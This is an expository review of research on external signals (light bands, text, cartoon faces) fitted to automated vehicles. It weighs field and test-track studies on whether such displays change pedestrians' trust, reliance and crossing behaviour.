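# Whether displaying a vehicle's intent to pedestrians raises trust in automated vehicles

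## What do driverless vehicles signal to pedestrians, and what counts as trust?

An automated vehicle steers and brakes itself, so it has no driver to nod to a pedestrian or wave one across. Carmakers and researchers have therefore designed lights, screens, sounds and moving parts to communicate with people outside the vehicle. Researchers call such a device an external human-machine interface (eHMI), or more plainly, an external signal. *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) mentions two early concepts, a Mercedes that projects a crosswalk onto the road and a car from the engineering firm Semcon with a smile on its front grille. Designers hope that such signals will help people understand the vehicle and therefore trust it.

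When a driverless car approaches a crossing with no traffic lights, a pedestrian waiting there has to judge whether it will stop, whether it will stop at a safe distance, and whether it will stay there until she is across (Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues, 2019, *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*). She may also wonder whether the car has detected her.

Part of the answer lies in motion cues, meaning what she can read from the car's speed, distance and braking. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2018), a technical report from the international standards body, ranks motion as a driver's most certain means of communication, because it shows what the driver is actually doing. But motion can be ambiguous. A car may be slowing for her or for the junction beyond her, and at walking pace there is little braking to see. An external signal is meant to help with that remaining doubt. (Researchers disagree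 about how far pedestrians ever depended on the driver's eyes and gestures.)

### What the signals convey

External signals carry four kinds of message.

| Message | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | What the vehicle will do next | The words "giving way" on a screen |
| Status | That the vehicle is driving itself | A steady blue-green lamp |
| Awareness | That the vehicle has detected a person | Animated eyes that come to rest on the pedestrian |
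| Advice | What the pedestrian should do | "Walk", or "You can cross the street" |

One vehicle can send several of these messages in a few seconds. Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *On face value*, fitted a Nissan Leaf with a strip of LEDs above the windscreen and an LED panel on the front of the bonnet. In one design, the strip stayed lit to show that the car was in automated mode, while a cartoon face on the panel looked from side to side. When someone was waiting to cross, the eyes paused on that side of the road, the face smiled, and a speech bubble appeared with the words "I am giving way". If pedestrians respond well to such a display, it is hard to know which of the three messages caused the response.

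Faas, Mathis and Baumann (2020) compared these messages in *External HMI for self-driving vehicles*. They found that a status message explained to pedestrians why there was no driver. Adding an intent message helped further, but people considered it a gimmick when the vehicle also displayed what it perceived.

SAE International, the engineering standards body, has recommended a status message in the form of a cyan lamp that stays lit whenever automated driving is on. But ISO noted a concern in 2018 that some road users might "game" a vehicle they knew to be automated, for example by stepping out because they expect it always to stop. Awareness messages can mislead when several people stand at the kerb, because someone the car has not detected may think the signal is meant for them.

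The form of a signal matters as well as its content:

- Light bands can run right round the vehicle and need no reading, but pedestrians have to learn what a pulse or a sweep means.
- Text is explicit. According to Li, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *TailCue*, it can defeat children and wash out in bright sunlight, and cultural differences limit it too.
- Symbols can borrow from what people already know. Holländer and colleagues used the green person and the hand from American pedestrian lights.
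- Faces and eyes imitate the absent driver, though eyes are hard to make out from a distance.
- Sound reaches people who are not looking. ISO nevertheless favoured visual signals in 2018, because American rules already required quiet electric vehicles to make a noise for pedestrians with impaired sight, and other sounds would conflict with it.

Lighting law limits the choice further. *Principles for External Human–Machine Interfaces* (2023), a set of 17 design recommendations from a German research project, noted that American rules allowed only white or amber light at the front of a vehicle. The United Nations regulation that many other countries follow did not then permit any additional visual signals.

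### Why many designers avoid advice

Many designers will let a vehicle signal that it is stopping but will not let it tell pedestrians to walk. The German principles advise against instructions because they raise legal and safety problems. A car cannot guarantee that other traffic will stop, so a pedestrian who obeys its "walk" sign could be struck by an overtaking motorcycle and would then have reason to blame whoever programmed the sign. Britain's Highway Code similarly tells human drivers not to wave, flash their lights or sound the horn to invite pedestrians across, as Large and colleagues note.

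Displays that avoid telling pedestrians what to do can be harder to understand. *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021) describes a Japanese display that lit up once the car had stopped, showing the single word "ugokimasen" ("not moving"). The researchers chose this word so that the car would not command anyone, citing liability, but they recognised that a pedestrian might think the car had broken down and was asking for help. According to the German principles, people in individual laboratory studies understood instructions faster and more easily than statements about the vehicle's behaviour, though this result still needed checking in real traffic.

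Intent and advice are hard to separate. The same principles that rule out instructions recommend considerate messages such as "I let you go first", which many pedestrians would take as an invitation to cross.

### Trust, reliance, acceptance and perceived safety

Studies of external signals often report that a signal "increased trust" when they have measured quite different things.

Most researchers take their definition of trust from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people come to depend on automatic systems. Jayaraman and colleagues quote it as defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". A pedestrian at the kerb wants to cross, doesn't know what the car will do, and could be hurt by it. Trust in this sense hardly arises when nothing can go wrong for the person.

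Reliance is acting on that belief, for example by stepping into the road before the car has stopped. Perceived safety is how safe the person feels at that moment, which may depend more on the width of the road or the speed of the car than on any opinion about automation.

Acceptance is a willingness to have driverless vehicles on the street or to interact with them. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025), the newer guidance on external signals, uses "acceptance" only for judgements of technology already present in people's surroundings, and "acceptability" for judgements made in advance. By these definitions, much of what prototype studies report as acceptance is acceptability. Liking a signal is different from both because it requires no belief about the vehicle.

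One of these outcomes can easily occur without the others. Suppose the woman at the crossing sees the car begin to brake when it is still far off, so she steps out early and reaches the other side without looking at the panel on the bonnet. She trusted the car and relied on it, but the display had no effect on her. A researcher timing her would still record a quick crossing in front of a vehicle with a lit display.

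In Nottingham, Large and colleagues surveyed 43 people who had been waiting to cross, and 37 said they trusted the vehicle to stop. Yet 25 of the 43 had not realised before crossing that it carried a display, and only 10 said the display had influenced their decision. Conversely, Li and colleagues point out that a pedestrian may fully understand the vehicle's intent from a signal and still hesitate to cross.

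### When trust is deserved

More trust is not always better, because trust should fit the system. Lee and See observe that people often fail to rely on automation appropriately. They argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand fully, as an automated vehicle is for a pedestrian with a few seconds to decide.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is more trust than the system's capability warrants, and distrust is less. Holländer and colleagues summarise two further parts of Lee and See's account, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely differences in trust follow differences in capability. Someone who trusts a car as much in fog as in sunshine, although its sensors work less well in fog, has poor resolution. Specificity concerns what exactly a person trusts. They may trust the car's brakes but doubt its display,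 or trust one operator's cars but not another's.

Earlier work on automation provides similar terms for behaviour. Proper use means relying on a system where it works. Misuse occurs when people, in Lee and See's words, "inadvertently violate critical assumptions" and rely on automation inappropriately. Disuse means rejecting capabilities that the system has. In *The more you know*, Kraus et al. (2019) treat trust as calibrated when neither misuse nor disuse occurs.

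Lee and See were thinking of operators who can switch automation on and off, which pedestrians cannot do, but the terms still apply reasonably well. Crossing when an accurate signal and the car's braking agree is proper use. Stepping out because the display is lit, while the car keeps its speed, is misuse. Disuse is staying at the kerb when a car has stopped and is correctly signalling that it will wait. Lee and See allow for degrees of reliance in general, and a pedestrian can likewise step off the kerb and then pause halfway to check.

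A study that finds higher trust does not by itself show a benefit. Higher trust makes people's judgment more accurate if they were too wary of a very reliable vehicle, but it puts them in more danger if they already believed a signal that sometimes fails. Experimenters can tell these cases apart only if they know how often the vehicle and its signal are right, or if they make the signal fail on purpose.

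### What the measures can show

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. Jayaraman and colleagues adapted an established scale that covers competence, predictability, dependability, responsibility, reliability and faith, with answers from 1 to 7. After every crossing, Holländer and colleagues asked people how safe they felt, how much they trusted the display, and how confident they were in the vehicle. Asking these questions separately distinguishes trust in the display from confidence in the vehicle, which a single trust score cannot do.

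Questionnaires are the only direct way to measure an attitude, but the answers also reflect other things, such as the type of crossing. The 30 participants in the experiment by Jayaraman and colleagues gave the cars higher trust scores at crossings with a traffic light, although the researchers had kept the cars' behaviour as similar as they could. Questionnaires also need to ask about liking separately from trust. Large and colleagues asked people how much they liked their designs on a five-point scale from "Don't like at all" to "Like it a lot". An abstract moving light averaged 3.6, but only 5 of the 18 people who rated it said they trusted it.

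One measure of reliance is when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Pedestrian simulators, which show a virtual street through a headset or on the walls of a room, can record this moment along with the positions of the pedestrian and the car. An early step shows that the person was ready to act, but the reason could be impatience or a clear view of the car braking rather than trust.

Jayaraman and colleagues tested how well pedestrians' behaviour reflects their trust in automated vehicles. In conditions with higher trust scores, people let the cars come closer before entering the lane and spent more time crossing when they had no right of way. They also waited longer before crossing, although the researchers had predicted the opposite, and their walking speed was unrelated to trust. Whatever the reason, waiting time is a poor substitute for asking people about their trust. The researchers suggest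 that trusting people felt less hurried. Traffic lights may instead explain the longer waits, because the analysis used average trust in each condition, half the conditions had a light, and people wait for a light to change.

When walking into the road would be unsafe or impossible, experimenters ask people to press a button or raise a hand at the moment they would cross. This gives precise timing and shows when they have understood a signal. But people risk nothing by responding too early, so the vulnerability in Lee and See's definition of trust is missing. The response is better read as a stated intention than as reliance.

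Gaze is the most ambiguous of the common measures. Jayaraman and colleagues treated it as a sign of trust when pedestrians watched the cars less, and in some conditions people with higher trust scores did look at them less while crossing. In Nottingham, pedestrians looked longest when the car displayed the cartoon face, which the researchers attributed to curiosity. A long look can therefore reflect distrust or curiosity. From video taken on the street, researchers could not tell whether pedestrians were looking at the display or at the car.

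### From the questionnaire to the street

A study's setting limits what any of these measures can show. Evidence about external signals comes from four main settings, each closer than the last to a pedestrian meeting a driverless vehicle on a real road.

Questionnaires with pictures or video are cheap and can compare many designs. They show what people think a signal means and which signal they prefer, but participants do not have to cross a road. *TailCue*, for example, used an online video study with 21 participants to test a robotic tail on a car and on a delivery robot.

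Simulators add movement and timing. Every participant can see the same car brake in the same way, and the experimenter can make it fail to stop without hurting anyone. Most experiments on pedestrians and automated vehicles use virtual reality for these reasons. *eHMI for All* (2026) used it with drivers and cyclists as well as pedestrians. The usual scene is one pedestrian facing one car on a quiet road. Large and colleagues caution that a real pedestrian's reasons for crossing, such as being late, are unlikely to emerge there.

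On a test track, participants see a real car brake in real daylight, but they know they are in an experiment and that someone has taken care to keep them safe.

That knowledge is absent on public streets, where researchers usually run hidden-driver studies, also called ghost-driver or Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which a concealed person drives a car that appears driverless. Hensch, Neumann and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Effects of a light-based communication approach as an external HMI* to study a light signal, with shared spaces such as parking areas in mind.

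In the study by Large and colleagues, the driver wore a car-seat costume made of reinforced cardboard and real seat fabric, looked out through a slot covered with dark cloth, and steered with gloved hands on the lower part of the wheel. A second researcher posed as a passenger in the back and changed the display by hand. They drove a fixed circuit of a university campus with three zebra crossings and one unmarked crossing point. Large and colleagues then analysed the behaviour of 520 pedestrians on video.

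The method captures things that a simulator leaves out, such as groups crossing together and people stopping to take photographs. But only 33 of the 64 people who answered the survey, about half, believed the car was driving itself. Another 20 were unsure, and the researchers count the result as a success because over 80 per cent did not think a person was driving. People chose whether to answer the survey, and the researchers could not link their answers to their behaviour on the video. The researchers also did not record the car's exact speed and braking on each approach, so the effects of the displays may be mixed with those of small differences in driving.

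Another limit remains however good the driver's costume is, because a careful human was doing the braking and the car gave way to everyone who wanted to cross. Pedestrians who trusted the car were right to do so, but they were trusting a human driver.

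## What happens when pedestrians meet a signalling vehicle in ordinary traffic?

Nearly everyone who met the signalling car in Nottingham crossed in front of it, whether its displays were on or off. Of the 520 people on the video, Large and colleagues recorded only four who crossed behind the car, three while it showed the cartoon face and one while it showed nothing. In every condition, more than 80 per cent of people crossed the road at a steady pace.

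Almost everyone already relied on the car, so a signal could do little to increase that reliance. But how long people looked, how long they took to cross, and what they said afterwards about the message differed between displays.

### Three displays and a bare car

The researchers drove with each of three displays and with none. One was the face with its speech bubble. A plainer one showed a car icon and the words "giving way" on the bonnet panel, while a light on the strip above the windscreen moved to the side where the pedestrian was standing. The third used only the strip, where a patch of light swept from side to side like a single eye, shrank when someone was waiting, and blinked to show that the car was giving way. *I, AV* (Large, Hallewell and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the same fieldwork, explains that the blinks spelled "I, AV" in Morse code, which few pedestrians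 could probably read.

The researcher in the back seat switched on the giving-way message as the driver began to brake. This kept the signal truthful, but anyone who saw the message could also see the car slowing. The driver stayed within the campus speed limit of 20 mph and braked gently. The car carried the research project's branding but was not labelled as driverless.

The team ran all four conditions on each day of fieldwork, in dry, bright weather. The 2025 paper reports three days of fieldwork and the 2023 account reports five, though both give the same pedestrian numbers and timings. Each condition had about 32 minutes of coded video, but the number of passers-by varied widely.

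| | Face | Car icon and text | Moving light | No display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians filmed | 276 | 71 | 74 | 99 |
| Average crossing time | 8.5 s | 8.0 s | Not given | 7.6 s |
| Average glance time | 2.9 s | 2.3 s | 1.9 s | 1.9 s |
| Pedestrians who gestured | 25 (9.1%) | 13 (18.3%) | 16 (21.6%) | 9 (9.1%) |
| Survey answers | 23 | 23 | 18 | None |
| Found the message clear | 15 | 14 | At most 3 | – |
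| Felt confident of its meaning | 15 | 16 | 4 | – |
| Trusted the message | 12 | 16 | 5 | – |
| Average liking, out of 5 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 | – |

### What people did in front of the car

People took almost a second longer to cross when the car showed the face than when it showed nothing, and half a second longer than when it showed the car icon. Both differences were statistically significant. Large and colleagues attributed the delay to curiosity rather than confusion. A display that keeps people in the road for longer has drawbacks as well as benefits, and in their 2023 account the researchers recommend caution about it.

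Crowding is another possible explanation. The face was shown for about as long as each of the other conditions, yet 276 people crossed in front of it, compared with 99 for the bare car and just over 70 for each of the other displays. The crossings must have been much busier at those times, and people often walk more slowly in a crowd. The researchers expressed their counts per pedestrian to allow for the unequal numbers, but this cannot remove an effect of crowding on walking speed. Their reported statistics also imply that they compared crossing times for only about 214 crossings, although they filmed 520 people.

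People looked towards the car for an average of 1.9 seconds when the light swept across the top of the windscreen, the same as with no display. They looked for longer when the car used either of the two bonnet-panel displays. Some people glanced at the car as many as six times.

More than 12 per cent of the pedestrians made a hand gesture towards a car with nobody visible in the driver's seat. Forty-seven appeared to be thanking it, nine were showing that they meant to cross, and seven seemed to be addressing a driver directly. Large and colleagues suggest that this supports human-like design, since people expect some social exchange. Their counts give this little support, because the same share of people gestured when the car displayed a face as when it had no display, while about twice as many did so when it displayed the moving light or the car icon. Crowding may also have affected the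 counts, since one person can wave on behalf of a whole group. The 2023 account does not establish whether people were acknowledging the vehicle or acting out of habit, and some may have believed that there was a driver.

None of this behaviour measures trust directly. Hesitation at the kerb might have come closest, but according to the 2023 account, the researchers could not extract it reliably. Pedestrians already standing at the crossing can be seen waiting while they decide, but those still walking towards it can decide without breaking step, so the video doesn't show any doubt they had. Coding from video also requires judgement. A second researcher coded a quarter of the footage again, and the two agreed on about 77 per cent of codes, above the team's minimum of 70 per cent.

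### Did the display make people trust the car?

The Nottingham survey by Large and colleagues can show whether people trusted one message more than another, but it cannot show whether any of the messages raised trust. Each of the 64 respondents looked at pictures of the three designs, picked the one they had seen (or had seen most or most recently), and answered questions about it. The three groups of 23, 23 and 18 account for all 64 respondents, so nobody rated the car without a display. The survey also asked how much people trusted the message, a question that cannot apply to a car that displays none.

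Most respondents who had been waiting to cross trusted the car itself to stop, but the researchers report this only for all the displays combined. Much of that trust may have come from where people were crossing, because most of the sites were zebra crossings, where British drivers must give way to people on the crossing.

The face received the highest ratings only for clarity, and by only one person, although Large and colleagues write in their discussion that it also rated highest for confidence and trust. Twelve of the 23 people who rated the face trusted its message (52 per cent), compared with 16 of the 23 who rated the car icon and text (70 per cent). The paper's abstract more accurately reports that both designs received the most positive responses. The face had the highest average for liking, but the differences were not statistically significant.

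It would be wrong to conclude from this that plain text earns more trust than a face. A gap of four people between two groups of 23 could easily be chance, and the researchers did not assign people to displays at random. The poor result for the moving light is more convincing. Few people trusted its message, 15 of the 18 who rated it found it unclear, and one remarked that they would need to meet it more often before fully trusting it. People seem reluctant to trust a message that they cannot read. Which feature made the other two displays easier to read is uncertain, because both used words and both sat on the front of the bonnet. (A later section deals with why a face might help.)

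Of the 43 people who had been waiting to cross, 17 (39.5 per cent) said they had noticed the display before deciding, and 10 (23.3 per cent) said it had influenced them. The 10 were probably among the 17, in which case the display influenced more than half of those who noticed it in time, although Large and colleagues describe them as a small proportion. All 10 had encountered the face or the car icon rather than the moving light. On these figures, the display's main weakness was that people overlooked it, and a more conspicuous one might have influenced more people.

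That reading assumes that people knew what influenced them and that the survey reached typical pedestrians, which it probably did not. Four researchers along the route carried a code that opened the survey when scanned, and they deliberately approached pedestrians who had reacted noticeably to the car. The number who chose to answer was about 12 per cent of the number filmed. Someone who has just pointed at a car or photographed it is more likely than most to have seen its display, so the share of ordinary passers-by who noticed it in time may be lower than 39.5 per cent.

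The respondents were also young. Forty-two of the 64 were between 18 and 24, only two were over 64, and none was over 74. Age appears to affect how people respond to driverless vehicles. swiss.tech's *How people on foot react to automated vehicles* describes a two-day trial of a driverless vehicle in Switzerland in which older pedestrians were more afraid of the technology and looked for eye contact with somebody responsible. Younger people had more confidence in it or were barely impressed. The trust measured in Nottingham may therefore be higher than it would have been among a cross-section of the public.

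### An automated shuttle on a Vienna bus line

*Understanding the Headless Rider* (2021) describes a study in Vienna in which researchers put a display on a self-driving shuttle. The shuttle ran on a public bus line in a residential district, where it shared the road with cars, bicycles and pedestrians. An operator on board could take over if something went wrong. For the study, 30 people walked along the route in August 2020.

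The participants were recruits who each received 35 euros and knew they were in a study, but they were a more varied group than the Nottingham respondents, with ages from 23 to 72. Each person walked 500 metres along the route and back, crossing the road in front of the shuttle at four places each way. The shuttle's display was off on one of the two walks. On the other, half of the participants saw an awareness message, an icon of whichever road user the cameras had detected. The other half saw the same icon with the words "bus brakes" or "bus starts", which the researchers meant as an intent message. The researchers varied whether the display was on during the first or second walk.

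The researchers expected people to feel safer and trust the shuttle more with the display on, and most of all with both messages. The questionnaires did not show this. Ratings of how safe people felt were the same after the two walks, and the researchers found no significant difference in how well people could predict or understand the shuttle.

Like the Nottingham study, this one has no trust scores for the vehicle without a display. The trust questions were about the communication, so participants answered them only after the walk with the display on. Trust did not differ significantly between the awareness message and the combined message. Participants rated perceived safety both with and without the display, so the unchanged safety ratings are better evidence of the display's effect. But with 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants also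 reported feeling safe to begin with, which left little room for improvement.

Responses in interviews afterwards were more favourable. According to the paper's main count, 14 of the 30 said the display had made them feel safer, 14 reported no change, and 2 felt less safe. (The breakdowns by display and by sex each add up to 11 who felt safer, not 14.) Those who felt safer mostly said they could anticipate the shuttle better or felt it had noticed them. Those who reported no change usually said they had already felt safe, because the shuttle was slow and they assumed it would obey the traffic rules.

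The two sets of answers probably differ because of how the researchers asked. In the questionnaire, people rated their feelings after each walk, and the researchers compared the ratings. In the interview, people had to say whether the display had influenced them, which requires them to work out the cause of a feeling and may also prompt them to say yes out of politeness. The paired ratings therefore deserve more weight in judging whether a signal changes anything. The interviews are better for explaining why some people valued the display.

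The shuttle's screen sat behind the windscreen, where reflections made it hard to read, and seven people complained that they could not see it properly. Participants also had trouble with the bars drawn between the shuttle and the road user, which were meant to represent the shuttle's sensors. Some thought the bars showed speed or distance. The paper states that 17 people found the display comprehensible and 12 did not, but its breakdowns by display and by age suggest that these figures are reversed.

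Two people felt less safe because the display did not seem to match what the shuttle was doing. They had seen the words "bus brakes", or the icon of a pedestrian, while the shuttle appeared to keep its speed or even accelerate. Such mismatches were possible because the icon came from cameras and software that the researchers had added for the experiment, and the shuttle did not use them to drive. One participant described a "good feeling" that the shuttle had perceived him or her as an active road user, but the icon showed only that the added cameras had detected somebody. A separate system controlled the brakes. Trust based on such a message is poorly founded, even if the shuttle itself is safe.

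The words "bus brakes" appeared only once the shuttle was already slowing sharply enough to trigger a motion sensor, so pedestrians learned nothing from them about what it would do next. The message described the shuttle's current motion more than its intent, which may be one reason the display changed so little. Even so, 10 of the 15 people who saw the words said the communication helped them understand and predict the shuttle, compared with 6 of the 15 who saw only the icon.

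Age mattered in Vienna too. Nine of the 15 participants under 40 said the display made them feel safer, but only two of the nine aged 40 to 59 did. Among those over 59, only one reported any effect on their sense of safety. The groups are small, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that results from a university campus apply to older pedestrians.

Half the participants became more positive about automated shuttles, and they mainly credited the shuttle's low speed and the way it reacted to other traffic. The display had little to do with the improvement. A minority had expected a more advanced shuttle and were disappointed by its jerky braking and the presence of an operator.

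### A disguised van and a car with no signal

Researchers at Duke University in North Carolina had reached a similar result several years earlier with a van disguised to look driverless. They tested two displays on its front, along with a blank screen. One display gave advice, using the walk and don't-walk symbols. Clamann (2017), in *Did It See Me?*, describes the other as giving information about the vehicle's intent, but according to Wang, Motamedi and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Implications of Automated Vehicles Providing External Communication to Pedestrians*, it showed the van's speed.

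The 50 participants took about as long to decide whether to cross with either display as with the blank screen, and the researchers found no significant difference. In the interviews, 76 per cent said they had seen the display but only 12 per cent said they had used it. When asked for the main piece of information behind their decision, 4 per cent named the display, while 56 per cent named the van's distance and 46 per cent its speed. (People could evidently give more than one answer.)

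By Clamann's (2017) own figures, three-quarters of the participants saw the display, but they still crossed as they always had, by judging whether they had time before the van arrived. This suggests a different problem from the one in his general-audience article on the experiment, *Making driverless cars safe for pedestrians*, which concluded that a sign is useless if nobody looks at it. A speed readout may be of little use to people who can already see how fast a van is coming, but the advice symbols were plain and did not speed up people's decisions either.

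In Nottingham, more than half of the people who noticed the display in time may have used it. At Duke, at most about one in six of those who saw the display used it. Making a signal more conspicuous would help in a case like Nottingham but do little in one like Duke. The samples are too small, and the questions too different, to settle which result is more typical.

Either result is easier to judge if we know how people behave when a driverless car gives no signal. Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) provided the first evidence on this in *Ghost Driver*, for which they devised the seat costume that the Nottingham team later copied. They drove a Volkswagen on the Stanford University campus, across the pavement at a car park exit and around a roundabout full of cyclists. The car had imitation sensors and stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car", but no display.

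Rothenbücher and colleagues filmed 67 people, only two of whom clearly tried to avoid passing in front of the car. Of the 30 people they interviewed, 24 had noticed that there was no driver and 26 thought the car was driving itself, so most knowingly walked in front of what they took to be an automated vehicle. Of the 22 who answered a question about whether the car had done what they expected, 19 said it had. The researchers concluded that designers might not need to add lights or a robotic face to replace the driver's gaze, since most pedestrians managed without them.

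The exceptions came on the second day, when the driver approached faster, stopped later, and briefly moved off again just as a pedestrian was about to cross. Both people who walked round the car did so that day. Others hesitated or stopped, and looked repeatedly for a driver. The car's inconsistent movement upset them when they could not tell what it would do next. A truthful intent message might have helped, but the researchers did not test one.

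Interviews at Stanford also show that trust and behaviour can be only loosely connected. People who had walked in front of the car without trouble still said they "didn't feel very comfortable" or had kept an eye on it. One person thought crossing had been riskier than it seemed because nobody was at the wheel, but added that a car without a driver makes no human errors. Rothenbücher and colleagues suggest that people had two kinds of trust, one based on what they saw at that moment and the other on their beliefs about automation in general. A display on the bonnet could affect the first more readily than the second.

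The Stanford study has limits. It took place in Silicon Valley, where people may know more about automation than elsewhere, and pedestrians could decline to be interviewed. The researchers did not film the same crossing with an ordinary driver, so they used their own judgement to decide which behaviour in the video was "normal".

### How far the street studies agree

The two studies differ most in how many people noticed the display, because this depends on what the researchers asked and what people were doing at the time. The Nottingham pedestrians were going about their day on a path between lecture theatres and the student facilities, and Large and colleagues asked whether they had noticed the display before they decided. The people at Duke were taking part in an experiment, and the figure of 76 per cent covers anyone who saw the display at all, so the two studies' figures do not measure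 the same thing.

An experiment with cyclists shows how strongly instructions affect what people notice. Berge, de Winter and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding cyclists’ perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews*, had 37 people ride past a car at Delft University of Technology. A seat costume hid the driver in half of the encounters. After four uninstructed rides, 30 per cent of the cyclists mentioned the missing driver. The researchers then told them to call out whether they could see a driver, and their answers were correct 93 per cent of the time. Some may have noticed the empty seat earlier without mentioning it, but the gap is still large. Researchers who tell people to watch for a signal will probably overestimate how many would see it on an ordinary street.

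Berge and colleagues also reviewed earlier hidden-driver studies with pedestrians. People noticed the missing driver in about 80 to 90 per cent of encounters, partly because researchers had made the cars conspicuous. They often missed external signals, and how often depended on how much the signals stood out. Even the figures for the missing driver may overstate how well people could see into the car. In the study by Hensch and colleagues, 79 per cent of participants correctly said that the car had no driver, but when the driver was not hidden, only 52 per cent saw one, probably because of glare on the windscreen.

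Text on a vehicle must also be large enough to read from a distance. Clamann calculated that the phrase "safe to cross" needs letters at least six inches high to be readable from 100 feet away, the standard for fixed crossing signals in the United States. That would require a screen nearly four feet wide, and a moving vehicle would probably need a larger one. A pedestrian close enough to read a smaller display may already have seen the car braking and decided whether to cross.

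The studies agree closely that people say they rely on a vehicle's speed and distance, whether or not it carries a signal. In Nottingham, 43 of the 62 people who named their most important piece of information chose speed or distance, and 10 chose the display. In Vienna, most of the 16 people who said the display had not changed their behaviour explained that they had relied on speed and distance, and one called the screen "just like a nice addition". These are people's own accounts, and a signal might influence somebody who does not remember it, but the decision times at Duke showed no such influence.

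However, all of these vehicles were easy to rely on because they moved slowly, usually gave way, and often met people at marked crossings or other places where pedestrians had priority. The studies show that a signal adds little to reliance under those conditions. They provide much less evidence about faster roads with no crossing, where pedestrians are less sure that the vehicle will stop.

Many people nevertheless want signals. In Vienna, 25 of the 30 participants considered external communication necessary or at least helpful, although the display had changed the behaviour of fewer than half of them. At Duke, 46 per cent said that a display makes the decision to cross easier, nearly four times as many as had used one. When Large and colleagues asked what a future automated vehicle should communicate, most answers named something explicit, such as a gesture, a light or a sound. These answers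 are evidence that signals could help people accept automated vehicles, or at least that people would like to have them, but they do not show that people trust vehicles with signals more.

Street studies provide the least evidence about trust in the vehicle. The Nottingham and Vienna researchers asked about trust in a message only when the vehicle displayed one, and the Stanford car never displayed a message. Wang and colleagues compared a hidden-driver car with and without displays as recruited participants watched it approach an intersection. The displays did not change how long participants took to decide, but participants gave better ratings for feeling safe and trusting the vehicle when the displays were easy to understand. *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026) describes a more recent field study in Japan, in which an automated vehicle drove towards recruited participants and sometimes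 passed without yielding, so they could not assume that it would stop.

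## Does a signal add anything to the way the vehicle brakes?

In Nottingham and Vienna, the message that the vehicle was giving way or braking appeared only as the vehicle slowed. Anyone who then crossed quickly might have been reacting to the display, the slowing vehicle or both.

Switching the display off for some approaches shows what the signal adds to one style of braking, but the signal might add more, or nothing, to another. Researchers therefore use a crossed design, which combines every state of the signal with every style of braking. In the simplest version, each participant experiences four approaches in random order: gentle braking and hard braking, each with the signal on and off.

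Comparing approaches with the signal on and off, under the same braking, isolates the effect of the signal, and comparing gentle and hard braking with the signal off isolates the effect of the braking. The four approaches together also show whether the signal matters more with one kind of braking. If it helps mainly when the car brakes late and hard, it is making up for poor braking. If it helps mainly when the car brakes early and gently, it is confirming what pedestrians can already partly see.

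### A self-driving car at a zebra crossing

*Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues, 2024) used this design with a car that actually drove itself. On the campus of the University of Alcalá in Spain, 32 people with an average age of almost 40 walked over a zebra crossing in front of the car. A backup driver sat at the wheel, but the researchers told participants that the driver would step in only in an emergency.

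An LED strip in the front bumper glowed red while the car cruised at 30 km/h and turned green when it began to brake. The car started braking 40 metres from the crossing in the gentle approaches and 20 metres from it in the hard ones, where it had to lose speed twice as fast. The researchers explained the colours beforehand, but said only that green meant the car had detected something in its path and was acting accordingly. They began with a run in which the car did not stop, so that participants could not assume it would.

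After each approach, participants rated their confidence that the car would stop and give way, from 1 to 7. The researchers do not call this trust, but it comes close to the belief usually meant by the word. However, the rating comes from a single question, which participants answered when they already knew the car had stopped. The researchers also recorded how far away the car was when each participant stepped into its lane, which measures reliance.

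The table shows how many of the 32 chose one of the top two answers, "a lot of confidence" or "total confidence".

| | Light off | Light on |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle braking | 15 | 26 |
| Hard braking | 10 | 17 |

The light significantly raised confidence with both kinds of braking, while gentle braking did so only when the light was on. Judging by what people said, the light mattered at least as much as the braking.

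How the car braked had more effect than the light on when people stepped out. They stepped out while the car was farther away if it braked gently, with or without the light. The light made them step out even earlier when the braking was gentle. When the car braked hard, they said the light made them more confident, but they stepped out no earlier. They also stepped out earlier in front of a gently braking car with no light than in front of a hard-braking car with one, although they reported similar confidence in both cases.

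Izquierdo and colleagues conclude that the risk people perceive in a car's movement outweighs what a display shows them. The timing of the light is another possible explanation. It turned green when braking began, so in the hard approaches it stayed red for more than two seconds longer, until the car was 20 metres away. A red light gives pedestrians no reason to step out, so a light that turned green earlier might have had more effect.

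Three-quarters of the participants were more confident about meeting automated vehicles on foot after the experiment than before it. The experiment does not show that the light caused this, because the participants had also ridden in the car as passengers and seen it stop repeatedly.

### A light that pulses before the van brakes

At the German Aerospace Center in Braunschweig, Lau, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *From Visions to Reality*, tested a light that came on before the van braked. They asked 43 people (average age 34) to cross a road on an enclosed test track in front of a Mercedes van. Blackout film on the windows hid the driver, and only one participant doubted that the van was automated. The pedestrians did not have priority, because there was no zebra crossing and the van came from the right.

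A cyan light band under the van's windscreen was off, steady or pulsing. The steady light was a status message, and the pulse added an intent message that the van would give way. Each light setting was paired with early and late braking, which made six approaches. The pulse always began when the van was 27.5 metres from the pedestrian's path. The van began to brake at that same point in the early approaches and 7.5 metres later in the late ones, a distance that takes about 0.9 seconds to cover at 30 km/h.

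All the vehicles in the two crossed studies approached at 30 km/h, but the names of the braking styles are misleading:

| Approach | Braking began | Vehicle stopped | Speed lost each second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcalá, gentle | 40 m before the crossing | At the crossing | 0.86 m/s |
| Alcalá, hard | 20 m before the crossing | At the crossing | 1.73 m/s |
| Braunschweig, early | 27.5 m from the pedestrian's path | 7.5 m from the path | 1.73 m/s |
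| Braunschweig, late | 20 m from the pedestrian's path | 7.5 m from the path | 2.77 m/s |

The "hard" braking in Spain was the same manoeuvre as the "early" braking in Germany, except that the German van stopped well short of the pedestrian. Neither study included anything like an emergency stop.

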